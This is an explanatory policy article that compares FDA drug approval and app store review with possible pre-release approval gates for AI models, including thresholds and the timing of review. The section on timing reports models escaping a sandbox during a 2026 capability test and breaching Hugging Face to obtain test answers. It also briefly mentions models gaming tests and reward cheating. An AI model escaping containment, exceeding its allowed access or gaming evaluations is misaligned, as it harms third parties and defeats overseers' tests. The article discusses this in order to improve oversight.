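# Drug-style approval and app store review as gates for the release of AI models

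## How do drug approval and app store review work?

In pre-market review, an outside body must approve a product before anyone may sell or release it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines this way, and Apple and Google review the apps that people install on their phones. Since 2017, researchers, campaigners and some AI executives have proposed that developers should also need an outside body's approval before the public can use a new AI model or an app built on one. According to the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, a system like drug approval appeals to them because it would make companies responsible for vetting their systems before release instead of afterwards.

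The FDA regulates drugs through what the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to run experiments on a new product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may market it. A business permit that takes only a fee and a form does not qualify, because the regulator can refuse the permit but does not require experiments. The FDA's food inspections do not qualify either, because the agency generally does not approve food before it is sold.

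### One drug, step by step

Suppose a company has a new molecule that might treat heart failure. The company first tests it in the laboratory and in animals, generally in at least two species, including one rodent and one non-rodent, because a drug may affect species differently. According to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, the tests measure how much of the drug enters the blood, how toxic the drug and its breakdown products are, and how fast the animal excretes them.

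Next the company needs permission to test the drug on people, which is when it could first hurt someone and is still years before any sale. Federal law bars anyone from shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, and the doctors who will run the trials usually work in several states, so the company requests an exemption by filing an investigational new drug application. The application includes the animal data, details of how the company makes the drug, the study plans and the investigators' qualifications. FDA reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the study, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, if the investigators aren't qualified, or if the application leaves the risks unclear. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research for patients; more often the reviewers send comments on the design. Separately,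 an institutional review board, a committee of at least five experts and lay people, makes sure that participants understand the trial and have agreed to it in writing.

Human testing then runs in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy ones, to learn how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. In phase 2, they test it in a few hundred patients with the disease, which is too few to prove a benefit but helps them design the larger trials. In phase 3, they enrol between 300 and 3,000 people and collect most of the safety data, because rare or slow harms tend to show up only in bigger and longer studies. Carpenter notes that the FDA follows the testing on roughly the same schedule as the company, though with less precision.

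If the results are favorable, the company files a new drug application. The application must contain everything the company knows about the drug, including studies from outside the United States, and the FDA can refuse it if anything is left out without explanation. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. A medical officer and a statistician then review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Inspectors travel to trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data, as the FDA's *Step 4* describes. In hard cases, the agency may hold a public meeting of outside experts, but it does not have to follow their advice. A senior official decides whether to approve the drug.

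Reviewers must decide by a deadline, called the review clock. *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, gives the FDA 180 days, which the agency and the applicant can agree to extend. In practice the FDA works to a longer target. Its performance goals commit it to act on 90% of standard applications for new molecules within 10 months of the 60-day filing date, or about a year after the company submits. Drugs that promise a significant improvement in treating a serious condition get a priority review, with a target four months shorter. If the agency misses its date, the drug stays off the market, because no company may sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

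When the FDA will not approve an application as it stands, it sends a "complete response letter". The letter must describe the specific deficiencies and, where possible, recommend how to fix them. The company can then withdraw the application, ask for a hearing on whether the agency has grounds to refuse approval, or resubmit, which starts a new review period of two or six months.

Every approval comes with a label, which the FDA and the company write together. The version for doctors has up to 17 numbered sections on subjects such as uses, doses and side effects, with a boxed warning at the top where necessary. The label is a large part of what the FDA approves, because the agency judges the drug safe and effective for the uses and conditions on the label. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other uses.

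Post-market monitoring is the collection of evidence of harm after a drug's release. Companies and others report adverse events, and the FDA inspects factories and searches health databases. The agency can require further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. For some serious illnesses, it deliberately relies more on this later stage. It may approve a drug early based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory finding that is likely to predict a benefit, provided that the company keeps testing. If those tests don't show the benefit, the FDA can withdraw the drug more easily than usual.

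### How long it takes and how many drugs pass

Clinical development takes much longer than the FDA's own review. It took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), a webinar notice from a company that runs trials and sells health data. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, an IQVIA executive writes in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). He attributes much of the delay to slow patient recruitment and idle time between trials.

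Most drugs never get that far. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* estimates that a drug entering phase 1 has a 6.7% chance of reaching approval, based on data for 2014 to 2023 from the company's subsidiary Citeline. The table lists Norstella's success rates alongside the FDA's figures for the size and length of each stage.

| Stage | People | Typical length | Share that succeed |
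|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | 47% |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
| FDA review | none | about 10 months after filing | 92% |

Other methods give higher odds. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, followed 2,092 active ingredients at 18 large firms from 2006 to 2022 and found an average approval rate of 14.3%, ranging from 8% to 23% by firm. They counted each ingredient once, up to its first approval, whereas Citeline (2024) included small companies and counted 10,954 programs, in which one drug can appear several times for different diseases. Both figures have probably changed little since, because success rates across the industry were the same in 2025 as in 2024, according to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA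 Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*.

The last row of the table understates the FDA's effect. Companies abandon drugs earlier, partly because they know what evidence the agency will want and partly for commercial reasons, such as a rival's better product. Carpenter argues that the main cost of this kind of regulation is the required experiments rather than the decision. The regulator probably sets a higher bar than a firm would set for itself, so firms test more than they otherwise would. They also have reason to behave well, because most of a drug company's future profit depends on new molecules it has yet to submit to the same agency.

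### How the burden of proof moved to the maker

Before 1938, American companies could sell most drugs without showing the government any evidence, and officials had to act against dangerous ones after they went on sale. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required makers to submit evidence of safety before sale, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

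Congress reversed that default in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required a company to show that its drug was safe and effective and that the benefits outweighed the known risks, and then to wait for the FDA's approval. The current regulation in the eCFR also puts the burden of proof on the company, since the FDA may refuse a drug either because tests show that it is unsafe or because there is too little information to tell.

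This arrangement made the agency's speed very important, and by the 1980s companies and patients, notably people with AIDS, were complaining about long waits. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which lets the FDA charge the companies whose products it reviews. For fiscal year 2027 the fee is $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and half that for one without, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The fees pay for reviewers, and in return the agency accepts targets for how fast they work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *FDA Drug Approval* (2020) that review times largely matched the targets. The drawback is that the FDA now depends on the industry it judges for part of its budget.

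The fees did not change the legal standard of proof, but the FDA has since lowered the amount of evidence needed to meet it. For decades the agency normally expected two large, controlled trials. In February 2026 its commissioner and the head of its center for biological products announced a new default of one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can come from animal models, related drugs or patient records. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) notes that Congress had allowed approvals on that basis since 1997. Former senior officials objected to how the two leaders had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single Trial Drug Approvals* reports that draft guidance went in the same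 direction. The officials who run an approval system can therefore change how much evidence they require, even when the system keeps its power to block products for decades.

### How an app reaches a phone

App review is much less demanding than drug approval. A developer opens an account with Apple or Google, proves their identity, pays a fee ($99 a year at Apple, $25 once at Google) and accepts a standard contract. They upload the app with a description, screenshots, answers to the questions that determine its age rating and a statement of what data it collects. Software scans the file for malware and forbidden code. Human reviewers may then open the app and compare it with the store's published guidelines, which cover subjects from sexual content to methods of payment. All this usually takes hours or days.

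If reviewers reject an app, they cite the rule it breaks, and the developer can fix the app and resubmit it, or appeal. Apple sends appeals to its own review board. Each new version also goes through review. After release, the store can remove an app because of a complaint, a new scan or a change of policy, and it can close the developer's account for a serious breach.

App store reviewers check the finished product for rule violations, but they do not require the developer to run experiments, like clinical trials, that show it is safe. App review is therefore pre-market review but not approval regulation in Carpenter's sense.

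The FDA's power to reject a drug comes from statute, while Apple and Google's power to reject an app comes from their contracts with developers. The FDA must decide on published grounds, give reasons and offer a hearing, and a company that disagrees with the outcome can go to court. Apple's developer agreement lets Apple refuse an app for any reason, even if the app meets every published requirement. Competition and platform laws, notably in the European Union, have limited that freedom. Apple and Google also take a commission on many digital sales and make apps that compete with the ones they review. They lose customers if their stores fill with scams, so their commercial interests can make them stricter as well as more lenient.

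### Where a gate could stand for AI

An AI system usually passes through several parties before it reaches a user. A developer first creates a model, a large set of numbers called parameters or weights, by training it on data. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which takes requests from other companies' software. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Other companies build apps on both kinds of model, and some of those apps are distributed through an app store.

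| Layer | Who controls it | What a gatekeeper could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer | An agency could require tests before any release |
| Hosted access | The developer or a cloud company | An agency could bar public access; the host could cut off a customer |
| Downloadable weights | The developer, until publication | An agency could bar publication; a download site could refuse the files |
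| App | The company that builds it | A regulator for one field, such as medicine, could require approval for that use |
| Store | Apple, Google or another store owner | The store could reject or remove the app |

A gate at the app store would be easy to build because the stores already review apps, but it would control little beyond the app itself. Store reviewers usually don't see the model that produces an app's answers, and the provider can replace that model on its servers without submitting the app again. Removing the app also leaves the provider's website available. A gate at the model would cover every product built on it. For open weights, the review would have to happen before publication, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. However, reviewers would have to judge a general-purpose model before knowing most of what people will do with it. The FDA has an easier task in this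 respect because a company tests its drug for a specific use and asks for approval of that use on the label.

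## Who has proposed an FDA for AI, and how well does the comparison hold?

The idea predates ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in his own name, set it out in a March 2016 blog post, *An FDA For Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016). The post begins with a Google self-driving car that had hit a bus in California the month before. Google's engineers were unsure how much the car was to blame.

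Tutt published a longer article under the same title in the Administrative Law Review in 2017. It was about software that learns from data instead of following written instructions, and that would soon drive cars, assist surgeons and help run power grids. Such software can fail in ways that nobody predicts and its makers can't explain afterwards. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!, answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", and its engineers could only guess why. Tutt doubted that lawsuits could deal with such failures, because a court would struggle to decide who was at fault when one company wrote the code, another supplied the training data and a third made the final decision.

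He wanted a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain, leave most of them alone, and require the most dangerous ones to be approved before sale. The maker of a self-driving system, for example, might have to show with 95% confidence that its cars would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a rate he took from American roads in 2012. The agency could approve the system for highways only and penalise anyone who used it elsewhere.

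The idea reached Congress on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could cause significant harm to the world. He named the design of new biological agents as one danger, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. In testimony that the AI Now Institute quotes, he asked for an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed that models pass specific tests before release, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and that independent experts audit the results.

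Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, testified beside Altman. Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* reports that Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, and an agency that could also monitor systems in use and recall faulty ones. He blamed corporate irresponsibility and widespread deployment for much of the danger, and in Time's *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech* he asked for independent scientists to examine systems before release, as in a clinical trial. Altman's licence would cover a company's work, much as a charter does for a bank, while Marcus's review would cover each product.

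That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed a government licence for widely deploying, and possibly for developing, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Altman's enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when he told senators that regulation should not "slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, worked out the comparison in more detail. Its report *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts and compared general-purpose models such as GPT-4 with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. It listed harms ranging from false advice about medicines to cybercrime and biological weapons. The institute was also concerned that a flaw in one model would pass into every product that other companies built on it. It therefore called for an approval gate for the model itself,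 with the burden of proof on the developer, and another for applications in critical fields. Regulators would also get advance notice of large training runs and the power to make companies suspend a harmful model.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) considered approval more practical for specific applications than for the models underlying them. The institute had brought together experts on drugs and on AI, and it took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It was concerned about systems with unverified benefits, which employers, banks and the police often use on other people. It wanted companies to show that a product is both safe and effective. For the underlying models, it recommended mandatory documentation and methods from financial regulation, because nobody can list a general-purpose model's possible harms in advance. By 2024 it considered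 any pre-market enforcement a distant prospect in Congress, although the White House made the FDA comparison again in May 2026.

### Why a veto and not just a fine

A company that needs permission to sell has to produce evidence that it would otherwise have little reason to collect. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies do test their models through red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful or faulty behavior, but the company usually chooses the measures, and red-teaming does not show whether a product works as intended. An approval gate would also shift the burden of proof to the company. In *An FDA for AI?*, a conversation published by Tech Policy Press, one speaker complained that under current rules the regulator often has to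 show that something is wrong.

The FDA's record suggests that companies complete studies in large part because the agency can withhold approval. Companies often promise further studies as part of an approval, but the agency then has less to withhold. Carpenter cites a count of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008, of which companies had fulfilled 26 five years later. A later study found that more than 70% of the commitments and reports for drugs approved between 2013 and 2016 were late by the end of 2020. The shortfall is large, though part of it may arise because researchers find it harder to recruit patients for a trial once doctors can prescribe the drug.

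A veto also binds a company's rivals. A developer that spends three extra months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and voluntary promises give it little protection. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* says companies have already broken such promises, and quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who concluded that nobody can rely on their goodwill. Fines bind everyone too, but large technology firms can treat them as an ordinary expense, which they can't do with the loss of a market. However, the veto applies only within the regulator's jurisdiction, and a small company will find the same tests harder to afford.

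The remaining argument for approval before release is that it can prevent harms that cannot be undone later. The American maker of thalidomide applied to sell it in 1960, and the FDA held up the application for a year because the company's claims didn't match even its own animal results. During that year the birth defects came to light, as Tutt recounts. The United States had only a handful of cases, from experimental use, against thousands worldwide. Lawsuits could have compensated those families but could not have reversed the injuries. The same would be true of a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, and the Ada Lovelace Institute adds that private insurance cannot cover losses on that scale. The argument is weaker for a hosted model whose likely harms are small and reversible, because the company running it can correct or withdraw it within hours.

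### Where AI differs from drugs

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether a veto could work for frontier AI. It is a revision of Carpenter's draft, written with Carson Ezell, also at Harvard. They widen the draft's definition of approval regulation so that the required tests can decide whether a firm may carry out any later activity, such as a large training run, and not only whether it may sell the product. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not qualify, because it required developers to report certain test results but did not make anything depend on them. Carpenter and Ezell take no view on whether approval regulation is good policy, even for drugs. They ask which conditions allow it to function for drugs, and whether frontier AI meets them.

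An agency first needs to know what it is approving, and with a drug, that is a molecule. Patients in the trial and customers at the pharmacy take the same substance, so the experience of thousands of people is evidence about one product. A model changes more easily. Its developer or a customer can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data) or connect it to software that lets it carry out longer tasks. Either step may change what it can do, and the agency would have to decide which changes create a new product. According to Carpenter, if the agency defines a new product too widely, it has too many models to examine and misses more dangers, but if the definition is too narrow, dangerous models escape review. He suggests that regulators define a standard evaluation for a set of models and then adapt it to new variants. Drug law once had a milder form of this problem, since lawmakers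 and officials had to create categories such as "new molecular entity".

The agency also needs to know whom to hold responsible. The company that deploys a model is often not the one that trained it. The deployer makes choices that affect safety, such as which filters to use, but may lack the expertise and inside information to test the model properly. The FDA handles a similar problem by dealing with a "sponsor", the firm that submits the application, whether or not that firm discovered the molecule. An AI agency could treat the developer of a hosted model as the sponsor. This would work less well for an open-weight model, because the developer loses control of the copies.

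Much of what keeps drugs safe happens outside the FDA. A doctor decides whether a particular patient should take a drug, an insurer can decline to pay for it, and both face professional or legal consequences for bad decisions. Carpenter and Ezell note that such institutions are at an early stage in AI. A chatbot usually has no prescriber, and its users can ask it about anything. Even when a drug is prescribed for a use that isn't on its label, a trained person has decided that it suits the patient. The developer of a general-purpose model can't leave that decision to anyone else, so reviewers would have to consider careless and malicious users as well as the intended ones.

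A drug that fails its trial and is never sold is also mostly harmless. But someone could steal the weights of an unreleased AI model and run them, or use what they learned to build a similar model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some approvals should come before training, or before a company may operate a large data center that holds such models.

### Harms without known probabilities

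Carpenter and Ezell think perhaps the most important difference is that drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, has recognisable signs, doctors can measure it in the blood, and decades of records show how often it occurs and how it develops. By contrast, some possible harms from frontier AI have never happened. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse than that, because people can't list all the possible events either.

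Carpenter uses a simple model from insurance to show what is missing. Total harm up to time t is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one event. To estimate X, a regulator has to know roughly how often the events occur and how costly they tend to be. Tutt's standard for self-driving cars fits this model well. If the true rate were 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a fleet would have only about a 5% chance of driving 265 million miles without one. A company whose cars managed that distance would therefore meet his standard, at great expense. For a model that might help someone to create a new pathogen, nobody has a record from which to estimate either quantity, and nobody can run a trial that waits for the event.

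Developers and governments use red-teaming instead, which Carpenter and Ezell compare to the stress tests that regulators apply to financial institutions. Testers imagine a bad scenario and see how the system holds up, so they can only test what they have imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use, because its training may have encouraged good behavior specifically in tests. Stress tests are the closest precedent for this kind of evidence, but Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that makes one a condition of releasing a product.

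Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology" to widen the range of scenarios. Experts, possibly with the help of AI, would write detailed accounts of harms that have not yet happened, as military planners do in war games, and try to estimate the damage. He warns against using the results naively, because someone can always imagine a model ending the world, and no model would pass if that were enough to refuse it. The scenarios should include what people would do in response.

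This objection is much weaker for everyday harms. Wrong medical answers and biased decisions about job applicants happen often enough to measure, so an agency could require trials that test for them, much like drug trials.

### Harm to other people, and tests that nobody sees

The FDA's central judgement is manageable because a drug's risks and benefits fall mainly on the same patients. With AI, one person may get the benefit and another the harm. A fraudster can use a persuasive chatbot to cheat other people, and an employer's software may reject job applicants without their knowledge. Clinical trials also limit the damage by starting with a few dozen volunteers. A small trial release of a model offers less protection, since a single malicious user could harm people far outside the group. Infectious diseases give medicine some experience of risks that spread, but Carpenter and Ezell expect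 common rules across countries to matter far more for AI than for drugs.

Approval regulation also depends on the regulator seeing the tests. A clinical trial is hard to hide because the FDA, hospitals, ethics committees and outside statisticians are all involved. An AI company can run its evaluations in private, often doesn't document them fully, and has commercial reasons to keep the details to itself. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator could go wrong as a result. It might observe the developer but see only some of the tests, or examine the original model but never see the modified one. It might also see every test and still miss a danger that the tests didn't detect. Banking shows how much supervision is possible. US regulators receive hundreds or thousands of figures from each bank every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

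Finally, a veto only matters if the agency can find people who ignore it. Insurers will not normally pay for an unapproved drug, and drug enforcement agencies pursue illegal makers. A small AI laboratory, though, could train a model without telling anyone, or move to a country with easier rules. Frontier models are easier to police because training one takes so much computing power that cloud companies and other suppliers may notice, and because the cost keeps the number of developers low. Cheaper training methods could weaken both advantages. Competition between countries doesn't always lower standards. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, but it moved towards the American model over time.

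### What might still carry over

Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for an FDA for AI may not exist yet, but that governments could create some of them. The US drug system took most of a century to develop. The 1906 drug law gave officials power over products already on sale but no power to veto new ones, and the later veto depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. An AI regulator could likewise begin with registration and incident reports. Reports of harm might show which events are worth counting, as early descriptions of poisoning in animals did for drugs. Carpenter points out that the number of illegal models officials catch would also give a minimum for how many exist.

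A more appealing idea to borrow is the surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumor growth that is used in place of survival. A score on a test of dangerous knowledge could similarly stand in for the harm itself. But doctors trust a good surrogate because they have compared it with what later happened to patients, and no one has comparable data for AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell see a related flaw in the whole gradual approach, which depends on learning from experience. The worst harms may leave no chance to recover and apply the lesson.

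Aircraft certification avoids some of these difficulties. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design after the manufacturer has shown, through analysis and test flights, that it meets published standards. Major changes to the design need further approval, and pilots and airlines need their own licences, so the system has established rules for modified products and separate operators. It also protects people on the ground as well as passengers. But engineers can estimate the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts, and AI developers have no equivalent calculation for a neural network. The system also has gaps. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX as a new version of an old design and left part of the checking to Boeing's own staff. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which new flight-control software played a central part,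 killed 346 people.

### Which differences are fatal

Most of the differences between drugs and AI change how an approval gate should be designed but don't remove the case for having one. An agency can write rules for when a modified model needs a new review and hold one company responsible for the application. If there is no prescriber, it can add a separate check in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are especially harmful. It can also count harm to people who never use the product. A legislature can solve the problem of secret testing by giving inspectors the right to enter and the money to hire staff.

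A regulator can enforce a veto on model releases as long as the models it considers dangerous come from a few known companies that want to sell in its market. The veto fails if people can train equally dangerous models cheaply and in secret, or download them from somewhere the rule doesn't apply.

Regulators cannot copy the FDA's approach literally because there are no indicators for catastrophic risk from AI. A drug company must show that its product's benefits outweigh the risks, but no AI developer can do this when one of the risks is a rare disaster whose probability nobody can estimate. An agency that insisted on such proof would have to refuse every frontier model or pretend that weaker evidence was enough. An agency could still require particular tests and refuse a model that showed a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards. This would meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of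 approval regulation, and it might prevent some serious harm. But a pass would mean only that reviewers had not found the dangers they looked for, which is much weaker assurance than FDA approval gives a patient about a drug.

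## What would be reviewed, and at what point?

An agency that requires tests must specify what a company has to submit, which models the rule covers and when the review happens. Drug law settles all three, but they are still undecided for AI, and a poor choice on any of them could leave a dangerous model unreviewed.

### The weights, the hosted system or the agent

Reviewers could examine the trained weights alone, the hosted system, or an agent. The hosted system also includes the developer's standing instructions to the model and the filters that block some questions and answers. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out long tasks with little supervision.

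Suppose a company sells one model in three forms. Its chatbot has instructions and filters. Its coding agent can read files, write programs and run them on a customer's computer. Its raw interface gives other companies almost direct access to the model, and they add their own instructions and tools. All three use the same weights, but their likely harms differ. The chatbot might give someone bad medical advice, the agent might delete a customer's files, and a customer of the raw interface might build a product that the model's developer never sees.

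The company then makes some changes. Whether each one needs a new review depends on what the agency approved in the first place.

| Update | If the agency approved the weights | If it approved each product |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the model to write better code | New review | New review of all three products |
| The chatbot's filters let through more chemistry questions | No review | New misuse tests on the chatbot |
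| The coding agent may work for a day without asking permission | No review | New tests of the agent on long tasks |
| Customers of the raw interface may fine-tune the model | Possibly a review of every customer's version | Tests of whether fine-tuning removes the safeguards |

If the agency approved only the weights, the company could remove every filter the next day. If it approved every version of every product, reviews would delay urgent fixes, such as a filter against a trick users had just discovered. A sensible rule would let the company tighten its safeguards at once and require new tests only when it loosens them or gives an agent more power. The FDA already lets makers of some medical software agree with it in advance on future changes.

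The agency would also have to decide when retrained weights count as a new model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in a later stage, reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for solving problems or writing working code. If a model counted as new only when its developer repeated the pretraining, a company could make a much more capable model without a new review. Data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) support this. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, with scores on an index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report.

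For a hosted model, reviewers would need to test the finished weights with the filters off, to learn the worst the model can do, and then test the safeguards on each product. For an open-weight model, the test without filters matters far more, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out.

### Which models the rule would cover

Developers publish far too many models for an agency to examine them all, and most are harmless. Laws and bills therefore set a threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), uses training cost and revenue.

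| Threshold | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | SB 53 |
| Training cost | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Revenue | At least $500 million from the system in the previous year | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Measured capability | No agreed figure; o3 scored 149 | Anthropic's index |

Compute has a practical advantage, which is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

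operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens comes to about 10²⁶. An agency could apply this threshold to a training plan, before there is any model to test.

But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, as Kaplan disclosed in December and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. A rule that covered only models above 10²⁶ would have missed most of the year's releases from a leading developer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the count includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get under the threshold by leaving out that part of the training. A reply to that post points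 out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, an agency has to halve its threshold each year to keep covering that ability. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

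A cost threshold has much the same weakness. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so many models below California's threshold would also fall below the bill's. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more computing, so the threshold covers fewer models of a given size.

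A revenue threshold exempts small companies, which is useful if the aim is to spare them the expense, but it works badly for review before release. A model not yet on sale has earned nothing in the previous year, so on a literal reading the House bill would not cover it on its first day. Lawmakers could count the whole company's revenue instead, though this would still miss a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers.

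Measured capability is closest to what the agency cares about, but choosing the measure is difficult. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. A limit of 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, but not o3, which had a loss of 0.902, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. The scores come from tests with somewhat different settings, so small gaps mean little, but this one is fairly large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that companies also measure loss on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Kaplan adds that developers could easily game a limit on loss, and that it might push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

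Tests of the finished model avoid that problem. But someone must run them before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and a company that wants to avoid review has a reason to test badly. Developers can also train for tests that are public. The US government's June 2026 order uses a classified benchmark.

The best arrangement is probably to require companies to test every model above a low compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and to use the results to decide which models need a full review. Mistakes in the threshold would then do less harm, because a harmless model above it would face some tests rather than months of waiting. A dangerous model trained with very little compute would still be exempt from testing.

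### Before training, before internal use or before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that they were looking for secret information to use in the test instead of solving it themselves. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that a research model OpenAI used only internally was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI detected the activity on July 19, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended.

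A gate before public release would not have applied to that research model, because OpenAI had not asked to release it. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. An agency would have learned little about this test from even a thorough review of GPT-5.6 Sol as a hosted product, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that such a review examines.

Existing rules did not cover the breach either. California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The companies explain this differently. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold. OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and this request suggests that timing mattered too. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two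 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, might not cover a repeat, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

Companies can also hold powerful models for months before releasing them. Anthropic's December data included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If review happened only at release, an agency might know nothing about such a model while the company's staff used it every day.

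A gate before internal deployment would cover these models, but it might not have prevented the breach. An agency would want to know how well a model can hack before letting a company's staff use it, and the breach happened during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI needed better isolation and closer monitoring during the test. An agency could demand those only if its rules applied before or during training.

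### Two gates modelled on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* (2024), a policy report based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft, proposes one gate before training and another before deployment. The process would cover any model that a company plans to train with compute above some large threshold. To get a training authorization, the company would have to describe the model, give a timeline, estimate how the model's abilities will develop, and let the regulator verify the safety and security measures that it and the company have agreed on.

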